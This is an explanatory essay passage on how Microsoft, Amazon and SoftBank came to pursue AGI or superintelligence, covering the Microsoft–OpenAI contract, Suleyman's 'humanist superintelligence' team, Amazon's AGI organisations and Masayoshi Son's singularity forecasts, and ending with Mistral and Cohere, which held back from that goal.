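Microsoft and Amazon each invested billions of dollars in a laboratory trying to build AGI, and each also set up its own teams named for AGI or superintelligence. Microsoft backed OpenAI from 2019 and formed a superintelligence team in November 2025. Amazon created an AGI organisation in 2023, the year it first invested in Anthropic. Microsoft was founded in 1975 and Amazon in 1994, so fear of AI played no part in the founding of either. But both had much closer contact with AI-risk founders than Alibaba did, because they were funding those founders' research.

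### Microsoft's fear of Google

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. In the unredacted parts of the thread, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admits that he had been wrong to be dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed to produce impressive game-playing programs. When he looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models, he got "very, very worried".

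Scott's main example was BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train its own copy, because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had BERT at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott found Gmail's sentence autocompletion "scarily good", and he thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

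Nadella replied the same day, copying in the finance chief, Amy Hood. He said that the email was very good and that it explained why he wanted "to do this". Forty days later OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

The email is unusually good evidence of rivalry because it is private and dates from the decision itself. But the rival was Google, and Scott was worried about infrastructure and products. He doesn't mention AGI or catastrophe in the readable text, though most of the email is blacked out and could contain other reasons. He did admire the "scale of their ambition" at the three laboratories, because it was improving everything from their data centres to their programming tools. An ambitious research goal could therefore be useful to Microsoft even if no one ever reached it.

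More documents came out in 2026, when Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. In April 2022, Nadella wrote that he feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* IBM had built the personal computer in the 1980s but left its operating system to Microsoft, which ended up with the better business. Nadella was thus already worried about relying on OpenAI seven months before ChatGPT's release.

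Microsoft also expected a large return. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Musk's lawyers used the 2022 email to argue that Microsoft's motives were commercial, so they had no reason to pick documents that suggested nobler motives. Quartz (2026) reports that Nadella was proud of having backed OpenAI when others wouldn't. That early support was risky, but it shows confidence in OpenAI more than a wish to build AGI at Microsoft.

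### A contract that depended on AGI

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this idea through later agreements. Microsoft could sell the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, but it would have no commercial rights to AGI itself. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived.

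A 2023 agreement, which The Information described the following year, defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A sufficiently profitable chatbot could meet the agreement's definition without meeting the charter's, while a far more capable system that OpenAI gave away might not meet the agreement's.

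The contract also restricted Microsoft's own research. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the contract barred the company from pursuing AGI and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also says that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, but TechRepublic reports that the ban covered only building AGI with OpenAI's research. The cap may have mattered more than the wording of the ban, since it would have kept Microsoft from training the largest models, whatever it called them.

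Microsoft's silence about AGI before October 2025 is weak evidence of what its executives wanted, because the company had promised a partner that it wouldn't pursue AGI. Alibaba and Meta were free to announce that goal at any time.

OpenAI had meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but the contract also gave Microsoft a reason to want its own. If OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft risked losing access to new models just as they became most valuable, and its products would depend on them.

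Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. The new terms gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025).

| | Earlier terms | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify the claim |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models | At risk once OpenAI declares AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |
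| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred, with a cap on the computing used for any model | Allowed, alone or with partners; computing limits apply if Microsoft builds on OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI |

The remaining limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. A declaration of AGI was no longer much of a risk to Microsoft, but by then the company already had a superintelligence team.

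### What "humanist superintelligence" means

Mustafa Suleyman announced that team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the contract changed. He had co-founded DeepMind and later the start-up Inflection, and Microsoft hired him in March 2024 to run its consumer AI. Karén Simonyan, who came with him from Inflection, became the team's chief scientist. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year, so the plan to rely less on OpenAI predated the new contract.

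In an essay published that day, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he distinguishes his aim from superintelligence in the usual sense. Humanist superintelligence would be "incredibly advanced" AI that always serves people, concentrates on particular problems and has limited autonomy. His three examples are a personal companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis, and AI that helps make clean energy cheap.

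Suleyman writes that any builder of superintelligence would face two problems, containment (securing and controlling the system) and alignment (making it care enough about people not to harm them). Both are hard because the system is supposed to keep getting smarter than the people in charge of it. A developer would have to keep solving them, since every improvement might create a new danger, and every other company and government would have to do the same. Suleyman says nobody he has met, including safety researchers, has a reassuring answer.

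This is very close to the safety community's argument. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had given safety a few sentences in his letter on superintelligence three months earlier. A reader who shared Suleyman's essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety community, was shocked that it came from Microsoft. The reader expected some people to call it safety-washing but thought it was an honest attempt to grapple with the future.

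Suleyman proposes building narrower systems, which he says should be easier to contain. He cites Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO. Microsoft reports that it solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved at most about 20%. Even if it performs as well in hospitals, a system that beats doctors at diagnosis is too narrow to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, as are chess programs, which have been better than any human player for decades.

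It is also uncertain whether a very capable system would stay narrow. MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that directs other models, and the models it relies on are general. Medicine requires reading, planning and reasoning about causes, and a model that does all of this extremely well could probably do many other things.

In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman says that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that developers will have to give up some capability to stay in control. For example, he wants models to communicate in language people understand. Models might work better if they exchanged long strings of numbers instead of sentences, but developers would then find it much harder to check what the models were doing.

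He is less cautious about self-improvement. In *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he told Axios that gains in performance would come from recursive self-improvement, which Microsoft was pursuing and should pursue. "We are accelerationists," he said. But recursive self-improvement is the main way a limited system could become unlimited, and he had warned in his essay that nobody knows what might emerge from it. The two positions are compatible only if Microsoft can keep control of each new version, and he says nobody has solved that problem.

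Albergotti believes the concern is genuine, because Suleyman was voicing it long before ChatGPT, but he also sees a business reason for it. Microsoft sells mainly to companies, which hesitate to trust unpredictable software with important work. He suggests these customers would be happy with a machine of average intelligence and superhuman reliability. Suleyman's limits may therefore hurt Microsoft's business less than they would hurt a laboratory whose only product was the most capable model available.

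### What the team did in 2026

In March 2026 Nadella reorganised the AI division so that Suleyman could give up Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and concentrate on models. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* reports that the Copilot app had just over 6 million daily users in February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT. Nadella told staff that Microsoft was "doubling down on our superintelligence mission", but the results he listed were mostly commercial, including lower running costs and models that met business customers' needs.

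The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* notes that Nadella had earlier expected AI models to become commodities that companies could buy from the cheapest seller. It suggests that he changed course partly because model makers such as Anthropic wanted to run more of the work inside other companies' software. If an outside model controlled what happened in Windows or Office, Microsoft would have given away part of its main business. Nadella expressed the same fear in his 2022 email, but more companies can now play OpenAI's role.

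In June the division released seven models for reasoning, coding, images and speech. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) again calls humanist superintelligence the ultimate goal, and says that such systems must remain tools subordinate to human aims. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a medium-sized model that Microsoft says it trained from scratch, without copying the outputs of other companies' models. Microsoft is also building a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system that will own the model. The project fits the idea of narrow superintelligence, although a company with no interest in superintelligence could have started it.

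By November the team had moved on to a second generation of coding models, but Microsoft was not yet fully self-sufficient. On the day it made these models generally available, it also released a model for automated decisions that it had built on Google's Gemma 4, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026).

Suleyman meanwhile became more specific about safety. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*). In September 2026 his division published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep people in control of its models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code will guide development from 2027, so it did not govern models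 released in 2026.

In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he wrote that he would also call for everyone to stop developing AI if consciousness started to emerge in training. This worry is different from loss of control, and it sets him apart from Anthropic, which treats whether its models are conscious as an open question. Later that month he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability and said he was "really, really nervous", as Abhijith (2026) reports in *Really, really nervous*, though a year earlier he had told Axios that Microsoft should pursue that capability.

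These promises would require a sacrifice only if Microsoft held back a model or cancelled a project because of them. A company whose models trail the leaders has fewer occasions to do so. When Suleyman formed the team, he expected to wait "a good year or two" for frontier models, and Microsoft probably wouldn't build a system that might escape control before it had them.

### Does Microsoft want AGI?

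Nadella has been much less interested in AGI than Suleyman. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he called companies' claims of AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real test was whether AI could make the world economy grow by 10% a year. Suleyman cites the same figure in his essay, but as a benefit of a technology that might be impossible to contain.

Nadella's remark is compatible with Microsoft having a superintelligence team, because he objected to claims of having reached AGI, not to building better machines. He also had a financial reason not to present AGI as a clear threshold that OpenAI might soon reach, since at the time a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to future models.

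The doubts extend further down the company, however. By August 2026 the superintelligence team was led by Ali Farhadi, a University of Washington professor who had joined Microsoft that year. When GeekWire asked him about AGI for *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), he said, "I don't understand what that means." He talked about cost, reliability and models fitted to particular industries, and argued that a narrow model beats a bigger one for a lot of business work. Farhadi may simply have been objecting to a vague term, as many researchers do, but little in his account of the team's work suggested superintelligence.

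The name and the arguments about control probably came from Suleyman, while Nadella wanted models that Microsoft owned. Suleyman had encountered the fear of AGI long before he joined Microsoft, which makes this the clearest case so far of direct exposure before a firm declared the goal. But Nadella was already worried about dependence two years before Suleyman's appointment, so Microsoft would very likely have built its own large models under a different head of AI. It might not have called them a path to superintelligence, although Meta had made the word fashionable five months earlier.

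### Amazon's two AGI teams

Amazon used the name AGI before Microsoft did but has explained much less about what the name means. In the summer of 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Rohit Prasad in charge of a central organisation for training large language models. Prasad had been head scientist for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and became head scientist for artificial general intelligence, reporting to Jassy. ChatGPT had recently made voice assistants look limited, so Amazon had a commercial reason to gather its researchers in one organisation.

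The second team came out of a June 2024 deal in which Amazon hired David Luan and several colleagues from Adept, a start-up that was teaching models to use ordinary software, and licensed Adept's technology. That December, Amazon announced an AGI laboratory in San Francisco, led by Luan, who would work with the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel. Both men had worked at OpenAI years earlier and may have brought the goal of AGI, and the fear of it, to Amazon, but a former job doesn't by itself show that they shared OpenAI's reasons.

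The laboratory set out to build agents that can act in the digital and physical worlds. Its first public product, Nova Act, came out in March 2025 and carries out tasks in a web browser. Building agents is a plausible step towards AGI, since a system that matched people would have to act as well as answer questions. Almost every large AI company was also working on agents at the time, including those that never mentioned AGI.

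Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023 and had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud and its Trainium chips, so Amazon earned money from Anthropic's growth as well as owning part of the company. Amazon could offer customers very good models without its own AGI teams, which weakens the case that those teams were essential to a research goal. It kept training its own models, perhaps for the same reason as Microsoft, to avoid relying on a supplier.

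In December 2025 Jassy moved the AGI organisation into a larger group that also designs Amazon's chips and works on quantum computing. Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the cloud business, took over the group, Prasad left the company, and Abbeel became head of frontier model research. By February 2026 Amazon was also working with OpenAI, and that month Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement on how such collaborations would fit their own agreement.

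Amazon seems to have used "AGI" mainly as a label for Prasad's organisation, which brought existing researchers together to build models for Amazon's products. Jassy has not made a public case for AGI as Wu and Suleyman have. The San Francisco laboratory's use of the term is harder to judge. Adept had described its work as building general intelligence before Amazon hired its founders, so Luan probably meant the term more seriously than Amazon did. Like Zuckerberg, Amazon may have found that the term attracted researchers who wanted to work on something more ambitious than a shopping assistant.

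### Acquiring a goal by paying for it

Firms that copy a competitor usually see only its products and public statements, but Microsoft had inside knowledge of OpenAI. It supplied OpenAI's computers, had rights to its models and stood to profit from its success, so that success alone did not threaten Microsoft the way it threatened Google or Meta. Microsoft started its own programme because it did not want to depend on a laboratory that might one day withhold its best work.

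The investment also made AGI a practical matter for Microsoft long before it was a goal. From 2019, Microsoft's rights depended on whether and when OpenAI reached AGI, and its lawyers had to negotiate what the term meant. Scott and Nadella had gone to OpenAI to catch up with Google in training models. They got better models, but also a contract based on AGI, an idea that Altman and his co-founders had taken partly from the safety community.

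Microsoft would probably have expanded its AI research without OpenAI, because Scott was already alarmed by Google. It is less likely that the company would have made AGI or superintelligence the goal of that research. Google's lead in 2019 was in search results and email, and Microsoft could have responded by improving its own.

Amazon is weaker evidence that companies adopt the goals of the laboratories they fund. Jassy created the AGI organisation shortly before announcing the investment in Anthropic, so the investment is unlikely to be where he got the name. Anthropic's founders talked about catastrophic risk at least as much as OpenAI's did, but Amazon, their largest early corporate backer, shows little sign of having adopted their hopes or fears about AGI. Amazon had bought a stake in a company that was both its supplier and a customer for its chips, and the deal did not require it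 to define AGI.

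## SoftBank: an investor's case for superintelligence

SoftBank Group is a Japanese holding company that invests in technology firms. In June 2024 its founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that the company's mission was to bring about artificial superintelligence. Like Microsoft and Amazon, SoftBank has invested billions of dollars in a laboratory with founders from the AI-risk community, in its case OpenAI. But it relies on OpenAI for its most advanced models and has not set up a competing team. Son had been predicting machines smarter than people since at least 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded.

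### Brain computers and the singularity

Son presented a plan for SoftBank's next 30 years, and a sketch of the next 300, at its 2010 shareholders' meeting. In the text SoftBank published, he predicted that by 2018 a single chip would have more transistors than the about 30 billion cells in the human cerebrum. He expected people eventually to live with "brain computers" that would gather knowledge and program themselves, and he wanted these machines to combine "super-intelligence" with kindness and love.

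The text mentions Twitter's change of name to X, so SoftBank has edited it since. But Quartz independently describes the same presentation, including the 2018 forecast and Son's prediction that in 100 years human intelligence would look like an amoeba's next to a computer's.

Son based his forecast on hardware alone. He treated a brain cell as an on-off switch, like a transistor, and reasoned that a chip with more transistors than the brain has cells would surpass it. But brain cells have thousands of connections of varying strength, and a chip also needs the right software. He was not responding to any result in AI research, so the capability explanation, at least the version based on GPT-3, can't account for his belief.

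Son was using the word "singularity" by November 2015, a month before OpenAI was announced. In slides from that month, SoftBank (2015) compared an IQ of 10,000 for AI with an average of 100 for people and an estimated 190 for Einstein. The following June, he dropped his plan to step down as chief executive because he had "unfinished business regarding the Singularity", The Washington Times (2016) reported.

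That year he bought Arm, a British company whose chip designs were used mainly in mobile phones, for $32 billion. He told VentureBeat in October 2016 that he had reluctantly sold shares in Alibaba and two games companies to pay for it. He expected the singularity within 30 years and called it the "biggest theme" behind his strategy, which included a new $100 billion investment fund. By June 2017 he was explaining SoftBank's mission in "the coming age of Singularity" to shareholders, according to SoftBank's *The 37th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2017).

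SoftBank's purchase of Arm was a costly commitment, made six years before ChatGPT. Its other investments are weaker evidence of a commitment to superintelligence. Son called AI the biggest revolution in human history when he presented the new fund's results in 2018 (Forrester, 2018, *SoftBank*), but SoftBank also invested in companies such as DoorDash, a food delivery company that does little to advance superintelligence.

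### "Born to realize ASI"

In October 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, Son predicted AGI within ten years (Reuters, 2023). At the shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024, he made artificial superintelligence (ASI) the company's mission. He said everything SoftBank had done until then had been a "warm up" for his dream of realising it (Reuters, *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions*, 2024), and that he thought he "was born to realize ASI" (Fortune, 2024).

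A year later he set a commercial target for SoftBank: to become the world's leading "platform provider" for superintelligence within ten years, with other companies building on its products as they do on Google's or Microsoft's. In his letter to shareholders, *It all began with a photo*, he wrote that he was "going all in". He estimated that in ten years a few leading companies would produce value equal to at least 5% of global GDP, with profit margins of nearly 50%.

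In June 2026 Son, aged 68, again postponed his retirement and said he would lead SoftBank for another 10 or 15 years, according to Jiji Press's *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade*. He wrote in that year's letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, that superintelligence was his goal for his 70s. He also wanted to raise the value of SoftBank's holdings, minus its debts, from 74 trillion yen to 1,000 trillion yen (about $6 trillion) by 2042.

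### How much smarter, and by when

Son now forecasts much less far ahead, and what he forecasts has also changed. The Japan Times (2017) reported his prediction of a chip with an IQ of 10,000. AI News (2024) and TechBullion described how he distinguished AGI from superintelligence at the 2024 meeting.

| Date | Son's term | How capable | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Brain computer, super-intelligence | Far beyond the human brain | Within 100 years |
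| February 2017 | Singularity | An IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for an average person | Within 30 years |
| October 2023 | AGI | Ten times all human intelligence combined | Within 10 years |
| June 2024 | AGI | One to ten times as smart as a person | In three to five years |
| June 2024 | ASI | 10,000 times as smart as a person | By 2035 |
| June 2026 | ASI | "Far surpass" human intelligence, with no multiple given | In Son's 70s, or about 2027 to 2037 |

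Son kept using the number 10,000 from 2015 to 2025, but its meaning changed. An IQ of 10,000 is only 100 times the average score, and that ratio means little because IQ ranks people against one another rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. His definition of AGI changed even more. In 2023 he expected AGI to be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, but eight months later he expected it to be at most ten times as intelligent as one person. Taken literally, his figures imply that the superintelligence he promised in 2024 would be far less capable than the AGI he promised in 2023.

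Son's lower standard for AGI let him say that it was close while reserving a grander goal for SoftBank. He argued in 2024 that people would not need to change how they lived if AGI was not much smarter than they were. In December 2025, he told South Korea's president that a human brain and a goldfish's differed by a factor of 10,000, RTÉ reported. The comparison conveys a very large gap but provides no way to test whether a machine has reached it. Superintelligence as he described it in 2024 would still easily meet Bostrom's definition, which does not require a specific multiple of human intelligence.

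### Arm, OpenAI and 8 gigawatts

Son says superintelligence needs models, chips, data centres and robots. In the 2026 letter he compares them to the four corners of an Othello board, which give a great advantage to the player who holds them.

SoftBank depends on OpenAI for models. It had invested $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13% by October 2026, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). It also owns about 90% of the chip company Arm. Business Standard's *SoftBank returns to profit in Q3 as OpenAI bet drives valuation boost* reports that SoftBank has also bought Graphcore, another chip company, and paid $6.5 billion for Ampere, an American processor designer. Arm now sells its own chips as well as designs, and it marketed a processor announced in March 2026 as the "AGI CPU".

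Most of the data centres are still only planned. SoftBank is working with OpenAI and others on Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centres in the United States. In August 2026 subsidiaries of SoftBank's energy company signed 20-year leases with an OpenAI affiliate for about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity. Son also plans a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, with power plants of the same capacity, and 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in France. In September SoftBank completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, which manages investments in digital infrastructure. SoftBank also agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB for $5.4 billion, a deal it expected to complete in late 2026.

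To pay for all this, SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion. "I was crying to sell Nvidia shares," Son said, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank founder ‘cried’ about selling Nvidia stake to fund AI bets*. SoftBank has also borrowed heavily, including through a $25 billion facility secured by Arm shares and a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI shares. If the shares behind either loan fell sharply, SoftBank might have to provide more collateral or repay early.

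SoftBank lost 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) in the quarter to September 2026. In *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, Kageyama (2026) attributed the loss to worries about AI investments. Observer's breakdown suggests construction contributed more, with a 597 billion yen charge from revised plans to buy power equipment. By 18 November, SoftBank's shares were about 60% below their June level, according to Business Standard's *Why SoftBank's Masayoshi Son regrets missing out on Anthropic investment*.

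Son is therefore taking a real risk. But buying shares in companies is SoftBank's ordinary business, and it can profit from OpenAI even if superintelligence never arrives. At the end of September, it valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion, up from a cost of $54.6 billion. Son's spending shows that he expects AI to be extremely valuable, but not necessarily that he expects it to become 10,000 times smarter than people.

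Son's comments on Anthropic also suggest that he looks at laboratories mainly as an investor. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, he said that not investing in it had been one of his mistakes. SoftBank had met with Anthropic, but Son said his company had already started investing in OpenAI. The dates are hard to reconcile. SoftBank had previously indicated that the opportunity came in 2023, but its accounts put its first OpenAI investment in the financial year that began in April 2024.

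He praised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "an incredible guy", but the reports do not mention the two laboratories' views on safety as a reason for choosing between them. According to IT之家's *孙正义坦言未投资 Anthropic 是个“错误”，软银对此深感遗憾*, he also said SoftBank's chips and data centres should serve Anthropic, because a company that supported only OpenAI could not be a platform. Under this plan, SoftBank would profit from superintelligence whichever laboratory built it.

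### A photograph and the question of control

Son traces his belief to a photograph of a microchip that he saw in a magazine in January 1975, when he was 17 and living in San Francisco. He writes that he cried because he felt he was watching humanity begin to create something more intelligent than itself. He cut out the picture and slept with it under his pillow. In 2016 he said he had been 19, according to a transcript in GamesBeat's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son explains why a $100 billion fund isn’t enough*. Either age puts the experience decades before OpenAI was founded, but both accounts are recollections, and the 2010 presentation is much firmer evidence.

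Son probably took the term "singularity" from futurist writing. VentureBeat connects it with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea. People interested in the singularity mixed with the early safety community, so Son could have encountered its warnings that way. There is no known contact between him and that community before 2010. Son gives long speeches about superintelligence and readily explains where his belief came from, so his silence about such contact is stronger evidence against it than Liang Wenfeng's silence is in his own case.

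Son had thought about the danger by 2010, four years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He said then that brain computers would raise the questions of whether people should allow something smarter than themselves and whether they would lose control of it. He proposed giving machines higher emotions such as love, because he thought these emotions would restrain machines as they restrain people. In 2016 he compared the singularity to fire and said that in the wrong form it could be "super dangerous".

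In his 2025 letter, he again warns that an AI without empathy could pose significant risks, but he largely dismisses the concern because he doesn't believe AI is "that foolish", since humanity created and nurtured it. Yet in 2023 he had said it was wrong to assume that AI couldn't be smarter than people just because people made it. It is unclear why being made by people should guarantee an AI's kindness if it doesn't limit the AI's intelligence. Bostrom argued that a system could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so kindness would have to be built in.

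Son has also been inconsistent about whether people or superintelligence would be in charge. In December 2025 he told South Korea's president that people would be to superintelligence as fish are to people, and likened the relationship to that of pets and owners who try to make them happy. Tiger Brokers' *South Korean President Meets SoftBank CEO to Discuss AI Collaboration* summarises him as calling for people to move beyond trying to control or regulate AI. Six months later he wrote to shareholders that superintelligence would be "a tool, a colleague, and a partner", guided by wisdom. Calling it a tool conflicts with comparing it to a pet owner, and neither of his letters explains how SoftBank or OpenAI would make such a system wise.

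### Does he say it because he owns it?

An investor with large holdings in AI gains when other people believe superintelligence is near. Son needs lenders and shareholders to share his optimism, and he has complained that the market values SoftBank at only about half the value of its assets. Critics suspected him of inflating markets long before ChatGPT. Fortune (2017) cited a Reuters opinion piece that called him "a one-man bubble-maker".

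Self-interest is a poor explanation for Son's earliest statements. In 2010 SoftBank was mainly a telephone and internet company, and he had neither a chip designer nor an AI laboratory to promote. An ambitious vision did help him persuade shareholders that SoftBank could become one of the world's ten most valuable companies, but machines that might become commonplace in 300 years were an unlikely selling point for a telephone company. He also showed the slides about an IQ of 10,000 months before he bought Arm, when a buyer hoping for a low price had no reason to publicize how valuable chips would become.

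Masayoshi Son's statements from late 2016 and 2017 are less reliable because he was raising the $100 billion fund at the time. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) quotes him saying in Barcelona in February 2017 that the singularity was why he was "in a hurry — to aggregate the cash, to invest".

The 2024 declaration falls between these cases. SoftBank already owned most of Arm, but it invested only $2.2 billion in OpenAI that financial year and announced its next investment, of up to $30 billion, in April 2025. After that, almost anything Son said about superintelligence helped SoftBank raise money, so his later speeches are weak evidence of what he believes. The same is true of his replies to sceptics, such as when he called talk of an AI bubble "an insult" in June 2026 (The Next Web, *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble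 is 'an insult'*, 2026).

Son's forecasts shortened from 30 years in 2017 to 11 in 2024, as SoftBank's holdings grew. That could be salesmanship, but AI had also improved enormously over that period, and Son said that AGI was coming sooner than he had expected. Self-interest probably influenced how often and how extravagantly he spoke about superintelligence, but it doesn't explain why he first came to believe in it.

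Rivalry with OpenAI can't explain that either, since OpenAI did not yet exist. ChatGPT did more to change what Son thought SoftBank could do. In 2026 he presented his goal as unchanged, writing that the brain computer he described in 2010 "is precisely what is now called ASI" and that his 30-year vision was coming true. But he had placed the brain computer in the part of his speech about the next 300 years. For 2040 he had described much faster chips and a phone that could store 500 billion songs.

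By 2016 Masayoshi Son expected the singularity within 30 years and was buying companies that would benefit from it. He said that SoftBank's purpose was to bring it about only after ChatGPT was released. Without OpenAI's success, he would probably still have owned Arm and predicted the singularity, but he would have had no obvious way to invest nearly $65 billion in building it.

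## Firms under the same pressure that declined the goal

Competition with OpenAI was not enough to make all of its large competitors pursue AGI. Mistral and Cohere, which sell language models to businesses as OpenAI does, did not adopt the goal in the first years after ChatGPT's release, and neither did Apple or the Chinese search company Baidu. Mistral has since moved part of the way towards the goal, while the other three seem to have kept their position.

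### Mistral's change of tone

Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind to start Mistral in Paris in April 2023, with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. Like Moonshot, Mistral owes its existence to OpenAI's success. Mensch told Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that the founders had been waiting for their moment and that "the hour came with GPT to some extent". But their aim was different. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, reports that all three wanted to open up the kind of technology they had been building behind closed doors for American laboratories.

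In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, notes that Mensch was also asking for light regulation, which gave him a motive to play down what AI might become. The remark is a weak argument, since doubting God's existence gives no reason to doubt that a program could match people at most cognitive tasks. But it does show that a founder could work at DeepMind and leave without sharing its aim.

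By January 2026 he was milder about AGI. In a podcast quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he called it "a north star", meaning a general intention to keep improving the system. A company could accept AGI in this sense without changing its plans. He also said that no single abstraction could solve the problems of a complex business.

The larger change came in May 2026, when Lample, the chief scientist, said that AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive "very soon" and that Europe must have access to it, according to Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem*. He feared that Europe could otherwise be shut out of a cure for cancer and other discoveries. Gizmodo took Mistral's executives to mean that the company itself needed to achieve AGI. Lample's quoted words are more cautious, because Europe could have access to a superintelligence that someone else built.

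Mensch did not follow him all the way. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), a CNBC interview published a few days later, he played down AGI as a concept and preferred to talk about practical value, according to the summary accompanying the transcript. But he has since become much more insistent on building the most advanced models. In October 2026 he said Mistral was only months from catching up with the American companies (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*). In November he told a Berlin conference that Europe would fall into a "complete trap" if it built industrial applications on other countries' models (DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*).

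Mistral's reason for this is rivalry between continents. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two weeks, and Mensch said this validated his warnings. The cutoff made the argument much more persuasive, but it can't explain Lample's statement, which came a month earlier.

Mistral has moved closer to OpenAI's ambition while rejecting the fear of catastrophe that originally went with it. In February 2026, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported, Mensch described warnings by Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei about extreme risk as mostly a distraction, and the risks themselves as science fiction. He thought the real danger was that a few American companies would influence how people think and vote.

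### Cohere's customers

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, before GPT-3. Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Frosst had worked with Geoffrey Hinton at Google. Few founders were better placed to see what language models might become, but they built a company that adapts models for banks, hospitals and other businesses. *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion* (Goldman, 2024) presented this as the opposite of OpenAI's approach.

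In December 2024, The Star's *AI startup Cohere to prioritize customized over larger models in enterprise push* (2024) reported that Cohere, unlike OpenAI, was not pursuing AGI. Co-founder Nick Frosst said that bigger models were not always better and that tailoring models to each customer would let Cohere use less computing power. The following month, Newsio's *Cohere co-founder sees big AI opportunity in enterprise* (2025) described him as "perfectly happy to stay out of the conversation" about AGI. Balakrishnan's *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence* reports that he has also said throwing money at AGI for consumers makes little sense when AI has more sustainable uses.

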